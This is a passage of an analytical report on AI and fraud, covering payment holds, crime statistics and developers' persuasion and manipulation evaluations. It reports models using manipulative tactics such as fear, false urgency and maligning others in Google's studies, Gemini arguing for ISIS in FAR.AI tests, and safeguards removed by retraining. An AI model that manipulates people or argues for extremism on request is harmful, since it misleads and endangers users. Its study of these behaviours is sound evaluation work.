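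**Payment delays.** Holding the first payment to a new account gives the customer and the bank time to notice fraud. In the phishing attacks that Oest and colleagues tracked, browser warnings took about 16 hours to reach full effect, so a 24-hour hold would often give the bank time to learn about the fake page before the money left. That estimate is based only on the timing of the warnings, and thieves who knew about the hold might keep their pages hidden longer.

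### Victims who send their own money

These controls are weakest against romance and investment scams, in which the victim wants to make the payment. The victim logs in to the real bank, so a passkey doesn't stop the transfer. Calling back doesn't help if the only number the victim has is the scammer's. The account name may match the one the victim enters, because the scammer supplied it. A victim who has fallen in love over six weeks will probably still want to pay after a day's delay.

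This gap is large, since investment fraud alone made up about two fifths of the losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Banks also have limited financial reason to close it where they rarely reimburse customers who were tricked into paying, as with the Zelle payments in the US Senate's investigation. Making banks cover more of these losses would give them a reason to intervene, but they would probably also delay more genuine payments.

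AI could make delays less useful against these scams. When a syndicate worker has to keep each victim interested, a week-long hold takes up a week of that worker's attention. Software can cheaply send affectionate messages throughout the hold and coach the victim on what to tell the bank. Longer holds might still work if they involve someone outside the conversation, such as a relative the customer has named in advance or a bank employee trained to recognize these scams.

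A bank could test whether payment holds reduce scam losses by randomly assigning large first payments to an ordinary warning, a one-day hold, or a one-week hold with a call from a trained employee. It would need to follow customers for at least six months, because some victims take a long time to realize what happened and others pay through another bank. Repeating the trial each year would show whether holds become less effective as scammers automate their conversations.

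## What crime records show

Crime records show how much victims lost, which phishing experiments can't. Since 2022, as criminals took up AI, reported losses have doubled in the United States and fallen by 30% in Australia. Neither trend shows AI's effect, because nobody knows what losses would have been without it.

### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began labeling complaints that mention AI. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 22,364 such complaints that year and lost $893 million. These made up 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints IC3 received and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

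The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 overall. Part of the gap reflects the type of scam rather than the use of AI. Investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other scams, accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. Among investment complaints alone, the average was $145,000 for those mentioning AI and $118,500 overall.

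| Crime type | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Tech support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
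| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

These shares are approximate, because the FBI's breakdown by crime type omits about a quarter of all complaints and 40% of those mentioning AI.

Only one phishing complaint in 240 mentions AI, even though chatbots are useful for phishing. Recipients usually can't tell whether software wrote an email. Victims of investment scams have more to notice, such as the fake celebrity videos that the FBI describes. The share of complaints that mention AI in each type of crime probably depends more on how often victims notice it than on how often criminals use it.

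Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses in the FBI's figures. The FBI concludes that many victims don't realize how much AI was involved. That is probably true, but these figures don't prove it, because some of the other scams may not have used AI at all.

The count could also be too high. IC3's label covers any complaint that mentions AI. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from an AI trading program would qualify even if people wrote every message. Victims can also wrongly blame AI, as listeners do when they mistake a human voice for a clone.

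SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article about these figures, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure probably does understate the money lost in scams that involved AI, because so many victims never report them. But it may overstate the losses that AI caused, because some of these victims would have lost just as much to a scammer who wrote his own messages.

Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to cloned-voice "family in distress" calls, about 0.02% of all reported losses, despite the publicity these calls get. The true figure is surely higher, but even a hundred times that amount would be only 2.5% of the reported total.

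IC3 didn't track AI before 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Even a rise in the 2026 count could just mean that more people have learned to suspect AI.

### Estimating what nobody reports

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to allow for victims who never complain, and puts the true American loss for 2025 at $148.2 billion. The calculation is short. In a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, 14% of fraud victims said they had reported it to the police. Dividing 1 by 0.14 gives a multiplier of about 7.1:

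$20.877 billion × 7.1 = $148.2 billion

The same multiplier turns the $893 million for AI into $6.3 billion.

However, the 14% is a share of incidents, not of dollars lost. If someone who loses $200,000 is more likely to file a complaint than someone who loses $50, IC3's records include more than 14% of the money lost, and the multiplier is too large. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges this but uses the figure because there is no established national estimate of the share of dollars reported.

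Other surveys would give very different totals. The Pew Research Center found that 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack told the police, which would imply true losses of about $80 billion. In a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey, the share was about 10%, which would imply $209 billion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumer complaints separately, shows how much depends on the largest losses. Consumers reported losing about $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024. To estimate the rest, the FTC (2025) used a study that matched the victims in nine fraud cases with complaints on file. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with average losses under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with larger ones. The FTC then divided the reported losses by those rates:

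- $154 million in losses under $1,000, divided by 2.0%, gives $7.7 billion.
- $12.6 billion in larger losses, divided by 6.7%, gives about $188 billion.

Adding the FTC's unrounded figures gives a total of $195.9 billion. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93% of the reported money. If every victim who lost that much had complained, the total would be $31.3 billion. The high estimate is more than six times the low one entirely because of an assumption about people the study didn't cover.

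Multipliers are even less useful for judging a trend. The Consumer Federation multiplied the FBI's total for each year by 7.1, so its estimate and the FBI's total both rose by 25.8% from 2024 to 2025. If the share of losses that victims reported had risen from 14% to 17.6%, true losses wouldn't have risen at all.

### How much criminals use AI

Researchers at Columbia University worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to estimate how much malicious email is written by AI, using emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They treated emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written, which let them check how often their detector wrongly labeled human writing as AI. They estimated that by April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise messages.

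By comparison, 0.5% of business email compromise complaints to the FBI mentioned AI. If AI also wrote 14% of the emails behind those complaints, only about one in 25 victims of AI-written emails noticed and reported the AI. The comparison is loose, because Barracuda's emails are attempts that it caught, while many of the FBI's complaints concern attempts that worked. But it suggests that the FBI's label could miss most scams that use AI-written emails.

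Hoxhunt's estimate for most of 2025 was lower, under 5% of the attacks it observed. The two companies see different mail and use different detectors. Spam also includes a lot of unwanted advertising, so the 14% compares better with Hoxhunt's figure than the 51% does. Neither company's estimate measures the harm the AI-written emails did.

AI companies have another source of evidence, because they can read what scammers ask their models to do. OpenAI found that scammers used its models mostly for translation and drafting, which matches what workers in scam compounds have described. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI help with romance scams. A scammer who rents such a service needs no technical skill.

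These investigations are good evidence of how criminals use models but poor evidence of how often they do so. Each company sees only the activity on its own service and investigates only the accounts it notices. A gang that runs a model on its own hardware leaves no record with any developer.

The FBI's examples come from victims and are broadly similar. Investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target. The FBI also describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, generally to get into a company's computer network. Reported losses from employment scams involving AI were less than $13 million, but that figure wouldn't include damage an intruder does later.

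### American losses before and after ChatGPT

If AI had given criminals a large new advantage, losses might have started growing faster as chatbots spread. The next table shows the FBI's loss totals alongside Australia's, each in local currency.

| Year | United States | Change | Australia | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | A$1.8 billion | |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | A$3.1 billion | +72% |
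| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | A$2.7 billion | −13% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | A$2.0 billion | −26% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | A$2.2 billion | +8% |

Recorded American losses grew faster in the two years before chatbots spread than in any year since. That fits the view that AI changes the form of attacks more than the balance between attackers and defenders, because if that view is right, losses should show no clear break from earlier trends.

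Slower percentage growth isn't strong evidence against the attacker view. In dollars, the annual increase grew from $3.4 billion in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2025. The pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom probably also made 2021 and 2022 unusual. Without AI, growth might have slowed much further once those effects faded.

Reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, mostly because the number of complaints rose by 17%. The average loss per complaint rose by 7%. AI could have produced more victims, but people may also have become more willing to report crimes. Even if none of the $893 million that victims linked to AI would have been lost without it, total losses would still have risen by about 20%.

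Losses did not rise most where AI seems most useful. According to the Consumer Federation, among the five costliest kinds of online fraud, losses to government impersonation rose by 97% and losses to business email compromise by only 10%. Criminals who imitate a boss's writing or voice should benefit from AI at least as much as those who pose as tax officials. Companies may have offset the benefit by checking payments more carefully, which individuals are less likely to do.

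### Countries where losses fell

Reported scam losses fell by 30% in Australia between 2022 and 2025 but doubled in the United States, even though scammers can use the same AI models, in English, to target both countries. Access to AI therefore isn't enough to make losses rise everywhere.

The Australian figures come from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). The centre, a government body set up in July 2023, combines reports to the police, banks and other organizations, and removes duplicates where it can. The centre credits cooperation between government and industry. Phone companies blocked about 493 million scam calls and 154 million scam texts in 2025, and the centre had more than 7,500 scam web addresses taken down. Banks have been introducing checks on the payee's name, and a regulator has limited cash transactions at cryptocurrency machines to A$5,000.

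The timing fits some of these explanations better than others. Losses fell most sharply in 2024, but some banks still hadn't introduced name checks at the end of 2025. Phone companies began blocking scam calls in 2020, two years before losses peaked. Blocking probably reduced phone scams, since Scamwatch, the centre's reporting service, received 74% fewer reports of scam calls in 2025 than in 2021. But scammers may have moved online, where about half of the losses reported to Scamwatch in early 2026 began.

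The centre also estimates that taking down websites avoided A$89.4 million in losses. It bases this on the average loss per reported web address, so the estimate assumes that each site would have gone on to take about that much and that the scammers didn't open another.

Australians disagree about what the latest annual figure means. *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, from the competition regulator, the ACCC, emphasizes the 29.7% fall from the peak. Consumer Action's *Wrong direction* emphasizes the 7.8% rise in 2025 and criticizes the government for not yet putting into effect a scam prevention law that parliament passed in February 2025. Both figures are correct, but they start from different years.

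The mix of scams in 2025 fits less well with the view that AI favors attackers. Investment and romance losses each fell by about 11%, even though automated conversation should save criminals the most labor in these scams. Phishing losses rose by 15.5%, and losses to payment redirection, in which a criminal gets a bill paid into the wrong account, rose by 9%. However, losses outside the five main categories rose by half, to A$872 million, and may include some investment and romance scams if banks sorted cases differently that year.

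The decline may have resumed in 2026. Losses reported to Scamwatch were 17% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*, which warns against drawing much from a single quarter. But by August, fewer Australians were reporting scams and those who did were losing more than ever, according to Switzer (2026) in *Scam reports fall but losses rise. Here's how to protect yourself*.

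Singapore's losses fell too, from over S$500 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026. Chua (2026), in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, attributes the drop in cases to anti-scam efforts. The total fell even though about eight in ten victims handed over the money themselves, which secure logins can't prevent. Still, a few very large thefts can greatly change a half-year total in a small country.

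In Britain, people tricked into making bank transfers lost £583 million in 2021 and £451 million in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. But losses in the first half of 2025 were 12% higher than a year earlier. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud. That gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious payments, but it also gives victims a new reason to report fraud, so recorded losses could rise even if fraud falls.

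A fall in estimated scam losses can be misleading. A survey-based estimate of New Zealand's losses dropped from NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million in a year, according to News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026). But the organizers had changed how they counted losses, and the new estimate is based on only 90 answers. The share of adults who had encountered a scam barely changed, at 83% compared with 82%.

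### Separating AI from everything else

A national total combines AI's effect with everything else that changed, so we can't isolate AI's effect from the total alone. Australia's losses would have fallen 30% if AI had no effect and other changes cut them by 30%, or if AI raised them by 40% and other changes halved them (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). America's doubling is just as ambiguous, because more complaints and more cryptocurrency could have raised the total even if AI had no effect.

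One check is to compare frauds that depend on persuasion with frauds that depend on it less. Among Americans aged 60 and over, the FBI recorded a 92% rise in investment fraud losses and a 50% rise in romance fraud losses between 2024 and 2025. Losses from card and check fraud, which often needs no conversation with the victim, rose by 113%, so something other than more persuasive scammers was probably pushing up the totals. More reporting may be one cause, since complaints from this age group rose by 37%. But the comparison is only rough, because card and check fraud losses came to just $72 million and some of that fraud starts with a phishing message.

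Comparing countries by language could provide a better test of whether AI drives scam losses. Chatbots wrote fluent English from the start but took longer to master many smaller languages. Until then, clumsy grammar gave speakers of those languages some protection from foreign scammers. If AI drives losses, they should have jumped in each of those speakers' countries soon after chatbots became fluent in its main language. The jump should also be larger than in English-speaking countries, because scammers could already hire people who wrote good English.

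Researchers could estimate when AI models began writing well in each language by having native speakers grade emails from older models. Within each country, they would compare scams that depend on written persuasion with thefts that don't, since a general rise in crime would affect both. They would need to analyze countries that introduced major bank or phone controls at the same time separately.

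They would also need to measure losses with surveys that ask a random sample the same questions every year, because complaint totals change with people's willingness to complain. If 5% of adults lose money to scams each year, detecting a rise to 6% would take about 8,100 respondents per country in each year compared, whereas the New Zealand survey questioned 1,180.

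## How AI developers test models for persuasion and manipulation

Developers have to decide before release whether a new model is dangerous, but crime totals come out long after the crimes. Several therefore test how well their models persuade or manipulate people. Some have also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to extra safeguards.

Some of these tests measure whether a model agrees to persuade someone (willingness) or how often it uses manipulative tactics (propensity). Others measure how much the model changes what people believe or do (efficacy). A worrying result on one measure doesn't imply a worrying result on the others.

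### Who has a threshold

Google has the most explicit threshold. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's term for a capability threshold, for "harmful manipulation". The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026) keeps this CCL but labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while interacting with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

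When applied to fraud, the words about interacting with people fit a chatbot that talks a victim into a bad investment better than an email that a criminal generates and sends himself. The harm also has to be severe. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and applied it to weapons and to the risk of models escaping human control, but not to manipulation.

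Google could still release a model that reached the CCL, but it would first have to add safeguards, write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and get an internal body's approval. That body may consider whether a rival's model is just as capable and less protected. Google also recommends guarding the model's parameters against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It sees no need for costlier security, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the April version as an improvement but criticizes its continued reliance on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

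OpenAI has dropped its persuasion threshold. Its original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical. Medium meant about as persuasive as typical human writing, and critical meant able to get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium. In MakeMePay, an OpenAI test that resembled social engineering, one model played a con artist and tried to get another model to hand over money.

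In April 2025 OpenAI decided to stop assessing its models for persuasion risk before release, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its framework's new definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

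Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on dangers other than persuasion, such as weapons and automated AI research. In the October 2024 version, the company acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said persuasion wasn't yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

Meta's threshold deals most directly with fraud. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 listed widespread economic damage to people or companies from long-running, large-scale scams among the cybersecurity outcomes Meta wanted to prevent. Meta said it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled such an outcome, and wouldn't release one that brought it significantly closer. The threshold depends on what criminals could do with a model, so a moderately persuasive model that could run thousands of scams at once might reach it even if a very persuasive one didn't.

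xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three abilities with both good and bad uses that the company assesses under its own framework, alongside cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. Listing an ability isn't the same as setting a threshold, because a company can measure something without promising to act at any particular score.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills some of these gaps. Under the voluntary code, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. This covers the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta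 refused to sign. OpenAI thereby agreed to assess a risk that it had removed from its own framework three months earlier. But signatories choose their own thresholds, and they don't have to publish everything they report to the EU's AI Office.

### Nine studies with 10,101 people

When Google announced its CCL, a DeepMind representative said the company had developed new tests involving human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests in detail. They measured the model's tendency to manipulate, people's beliefs, and what people did afterward.

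The researchers treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses people's reasoning, for example by frightening them or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion instead gives people facts and reasons they can examine.

The model was Gemini 3 Pro, Google's best at the time. The researchers ran one study on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries, with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

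- In the explicit steering condition, people chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- In the non-explicit steering condition, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- In the control condition, people read information cards that argued for one side, and no AI was involved.

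All participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Those in the AI conditions then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. Afterward, all participants gave their view again and decided whether to take two actions, one of which involved money.

In the public policy studies, people discussed a national issue and could then sign a petition and donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further $1 bonus on their chosen plan. In the health studies, participants compared two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The amounts were similar in Britain and India. The campaign groups, funds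 and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. Beliefs could strengthen in people who started out neutral or leaning the model's way, and flip in people who started on the other side. The table shows which differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
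|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering did best | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards |
| Belief flipped | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Explicit steering beat the cards and non-explicit steering |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
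| Committed money | No significant difference | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No significant difference |

The model changed some beliefs in all three subjects but got people to commit more money only in finance. With about 1,100 people per condition in each subject, even modest differences could be statistically significant, so the table shows where effects were detectable but not how large they were.

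#### What the money result means

The finance result is less alarming than it may sound, because participants could expect to gain from staking money, whereas donors in the policy study simply lost theirs. The researchers told participants that a replay of past markets would double their stake, leave it unchanged or halve it. If those outcomes were equally likely, each dollar staked would pay back about $1.17 on average, so staking the bonus may have been sensible. The measure also seems to count money staked on whichever plan participants ended up with, including one the model had argued against.

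The chat may also have helped people understand the investment. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that it let participants engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. The study had no fourth group that chatted with a model giving balanced information, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's persuasion from the effect of a chat being more interesting than a stack of cards.

The cards are also a weak baseline. Comparing the model with them shows what it adds to written arguments, but a criminal without AI can use a human con artist. The studies therefore don't measure how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the best alternative, which is the uplift that matters for fraud.

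#### Why health looked different

The model was least effective on health. Akbulut and colleagues found that the cards were unusually persuasive in the health studies, which may be one reason. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarized search results.

The strength of the cards matters because the researchers report each effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in an AI condition with the odds among card readers. If 30% of people changed their minds after a chat, the odds ratio would be 2.4 with weak cards that changed 15% of readers' minds, but only 1.3 with better cards that changed 25%.

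The model may also have argued less well about health, where participants found it more repetitive, less engaging and less knowledgeable than on the other subjects. The researchers think its built-in caution about medical topics may have kept it close to the information it had been given.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's summary of the research, King (2026) argues for testing each high-stakes subject separately because success in one didn't predict success in another. This conclusion is fair even if the cards explain some of the difference between subjects. A company that had tested only health would have concluded that its model had almost no influence on behavior.

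#### Beliefs and actions by country

Results differed by country on every measure in every subject, mostly between India and the other two countries, the US and the UK. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions that followed the health and policy conversations, even though a smaller share of them became more convinced. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

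In India, a test that measured only beliefs would therefore have missed much of what people did. But these comparisons pooled the conditions, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give to charity, with or without an AI. The comparisons are better evidence that results from one country don't apply to another than that Indians are easier for an AI to manipulate.

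### More manipulation, no more success

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether developers could count manipulative tactics instead of running a study of thousands of people, and found that counting doesn't work reliably. Counting would be more convenient because software can do it in an afternoon, while a study that large takes money, time and ethical approval.

The researchers looked for eight tactics in the model's replies, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and "othering and maligning", which means turning people against another group. An AI model counted the tactics. The researchers checked its judgments against human ones, including 5,401 labels from crowd workers, but only for conversations about public policy, so they published propensity results only for that subject.

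The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies with explicit steering, and in 8.8% with non-explicit steering, when it was given only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. If the tactics were spread evenly across replies, a five-reply conversation would have an 84% chance of containing at least one of them with explicit steering and a 37% chance with non-explicit steering.

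Yet the two versions of the model were about equally successful on public policy. The version that used manipulative tactics three and a half times as often did not produce significantly more changed beliefs, signatures or donations.

A finding of "no significant gain" does not rule out a small one. If half of the people in each condition counted toward a given measure of belief, and about 30% of them changed their minds, the study would reliably detect only a gap of about 8 percentage points or more between the two versions. Explicit steering also did better on one belief measure in finance and one in health, where the researchers published no count of tactics. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that propensity is an unreliable guide to efficacy, but not that manipulation never helps.

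Results varied by tactic. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned others or made the person doubt their surroundings, for example by suggesting they couldn't trust what they heard elsewhere.

These correlations don't show that fear backfires, because a model might turn to fear when someone is already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct these results for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. An experiment that randomly told the model to use or avoid one tactic at a time would separate cause from effect.

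Other research suggests why manipulation might add little. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual information. Personalization and model size mattered less. If facts are the main reason people are persuaded, a model told to argue honestly for one side can already use the most effective method, and threats and guilt may only put people off.

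That explanation may not hold for scams, because the facts usually don't support the scammer's claims. A fake investment platform, for example, has no real returns to cite. A scammer can invent them, but the researchers had told the non-explicit version of the model not to do that. The studies also excluded romance and companionship, audio and video, and content that a criminal generates with a model for someone else to send.

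### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google had already used a smaller version of the test to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro reached the critical capability level (CCL). Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model did not.

The published study covered 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of optional manipulative tactics, and the other 189 read cards. The researchers measured changes in belief, and used donations and petitions to measure action. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other.

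The newer model used manipulative tactics more often than the older one, both when told to persuade and when asked only to help someone reach a decision. Google saw no sign that this made the model more effective. Google based its verdict mainly on efficacy because the critical capability level (CCL) concerns what a model can do to people, not how often it uses manipulative tactics.

Google says the results did not come near its alert threshold, which is set below the CCL. Its section on manipulation doesn't give the threshold as a number, so outsiders can't judge how far below it the results were, or whether the study was large enough to show that a result just under the threshold was safely under it. Even if each model had been tested on 421 people, the study would often have missed a difference between models of less than about 9 percentage points. Each model in a series could therefore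 be slightly more persuasive than the last without any single increase being statistically significant. Comparing every new model with the same fixed baseline, as Google also does, protects against this better than comparing it with its predecessor.

The evidence published with the model was also narrower than the threshold, which covers high-stakes situations in general. It came from public policy questions put to people in Britain. A later, larger study by Akbulut and colleagues found that results from one subject or country are not a good guide to others, and that the same model was most effective in finance. The verdict was probably still right, because persuading people to stake a dollar falls far short of severe harm.

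### Newer models

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes 15 pages to manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of them assess the model against the CCL. The report also covers how manipulation could lead to harm, how Google got the model to perform at its best, and what independent testers did.

The same report's chapter on whether misuse safeguards work has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation. That would be consistent with the model staying below the manipulation CCL, because Google's framework requires the company to develop and test safeguards for any misuse threshold a model reaches.

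No comparable verdict seems to exist for the other two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had dropped its persuasion threshold long before Astra came out, and Anthropic's thresholds have covered other dangers. Both companies may still run persuasion tests, as they are expected to under the EU code. But without a published threshold, neither company would be publicly committed to act on a high score, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the score was too high.

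This makes the leading models hard to compare. Google has published the materials for its human studies, so an outside group could run the same test on all three. A study of finance in one country would need about 4,400 participants, with 1,100 assigned to each model and another 1,100 assigned to read cards instead. That is less than half the number Google recruited for its nine studies.

### Whether models agree to try

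FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, has tested whether models will attempt persuasion that they ought to refuse. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval, introduced in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, gives a model a position to argue and has it talk to a simulated user. Another model then judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The test measures only whether models are willing to try, not whether they change what people believe or do, because the user is simulated.

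In August 2025, FAR.AI highlighted results for four models: GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. They made fewer attempts on plainly harmful subjects, but even the most cautious of them sometimes tried. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS. FAR.AI also found that people could get past a model's safeguards by retraining it to stop refusing.

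Kowal and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in February 2026. GPT and Claude models now almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, without the researchers using any tricks.

By contrast, Google's own report on Gemini 3 Pro says that few of the model's responses were overtly harmful when external testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and threats to democracy. Both results could be accurate, because the prompts and the scoring differed. FAR.AI asked directly for persuasion and counted every attempt, whereas Google's testers counted only responses that their software classed as overtly harmful, which might not include a calm, friendly argument for an extreme position. FAR.AI's result is the better guide to how the model responds when someone simply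 asks it to persuade.

It may already be out of date, because Google released a successor in the same month as the retest, according to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Google has since released Gemini 4. The change in GPT and Claude within six months shows that developers can reduce compliance quickly.

FAR.AI's finding is consistent with Google's verdict on the CCL, because a model can agree to argue for anything and still persuade few people. Google's human studies deliberately left out the subjects that FAR.AI tests. King says the studies measured general manipulative ability, and that Google separately tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety.

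Refusal rates on extreme topics are also a poor guide to whether a model will help with fraud, because a scammer's request can look like ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about phishing emails. A model that refused all of FAR.AI's extreme requests might still write a scammer's script, as most models were willing to do in Squire's test of a marketplace fraud.

### Shanghai's warning lines

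Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tests models from many developers. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation as one of seven areas of risk, alongside cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and several ways people could lose control of AI. For each area, the lab considers where someone would use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible.

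The laboratory sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risks it considers intolerable. As of July 2025, no model had crossed a red line in any area. Most models had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because of how effectively they influenced people, but none had crossed the one for cyberattacks.

This test mainly measures belief change, so it is stronger evidence of persuasive ability than FAR.AI's test. But it doesn't establish that people would act on their new opinions or pay anyone. In Google's tests on public policy and health, for example, the model changed people's beliefs without getting them to commit more money.

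An updated edition in 2026 tested newer models by having them persuade other models. This is much cheaper than recruiting people and lets a laboratory test each new model within days. But simulated people behave differently from real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues ran some of their policy conversations with a simulated participant, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with humans, whether or not it was told to manipulate. The same caution applies to FAR.AI's simulated users and to OpenAI's old MakeMePay test, in which the model playing the target had no real money to lose.

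Shanghai's yellow line and Google's alert threshold are both early warnings, but most models were over the yellow line in July 2025, while Gemini 3 Pro was well under Google's threshold four months later. Both results could be right, because the laboratories used different tests and each set its own threshold. Google's is meant to show when a model is approaching the ability to cause severe harm, while *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets the yellow line where models already influence people effectively. Most fraud falls between the two, because a scam can ruin a victim and still be far from harm on a severe scale.

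## What the fraud evidence implies for persuasion thresholds

There are four good reasons to doubt that a persuasion threshold would safeguard against fraud, even though fraud is one of the clearest ways a persuasive model could hurt people. Each reason has a reasonable reply, and the replies mostly favor a different kind of threshold, based on how much cheaper a model makes successful fraud.

### Whether persuasion scores predict fraud

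Someone who reads a login code to a fake bank employee has trusted a false identity for two minutes and taken one action, without changing their mind about anything important. Persuasion tests usually measure whether people move towards an opinion after hearing arguments for it. A model could be good at getting people to trust a false identity and poor at changing their opinions, or the reverse.

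Google's human studies also left out much of what makes fraud difficult. In the finance studies, Akbulut and colleagues told participants that they were testing an investment platform, which gave the model credibility that a scammer has to earn. In the policy studies, the researchers didn't let participants leave the browser window, so nobody could look up the campaign groups and find that they didn't exist. A scammer's victim can search the web or phone a relative.

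Still, fraud and honest persuasion may draw on the same conversational skills, since both require keeping someone talking, answering objections and sounding knowledgeable. In the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, the AI partner won more trust than the human partner and got more people to install an app. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade.

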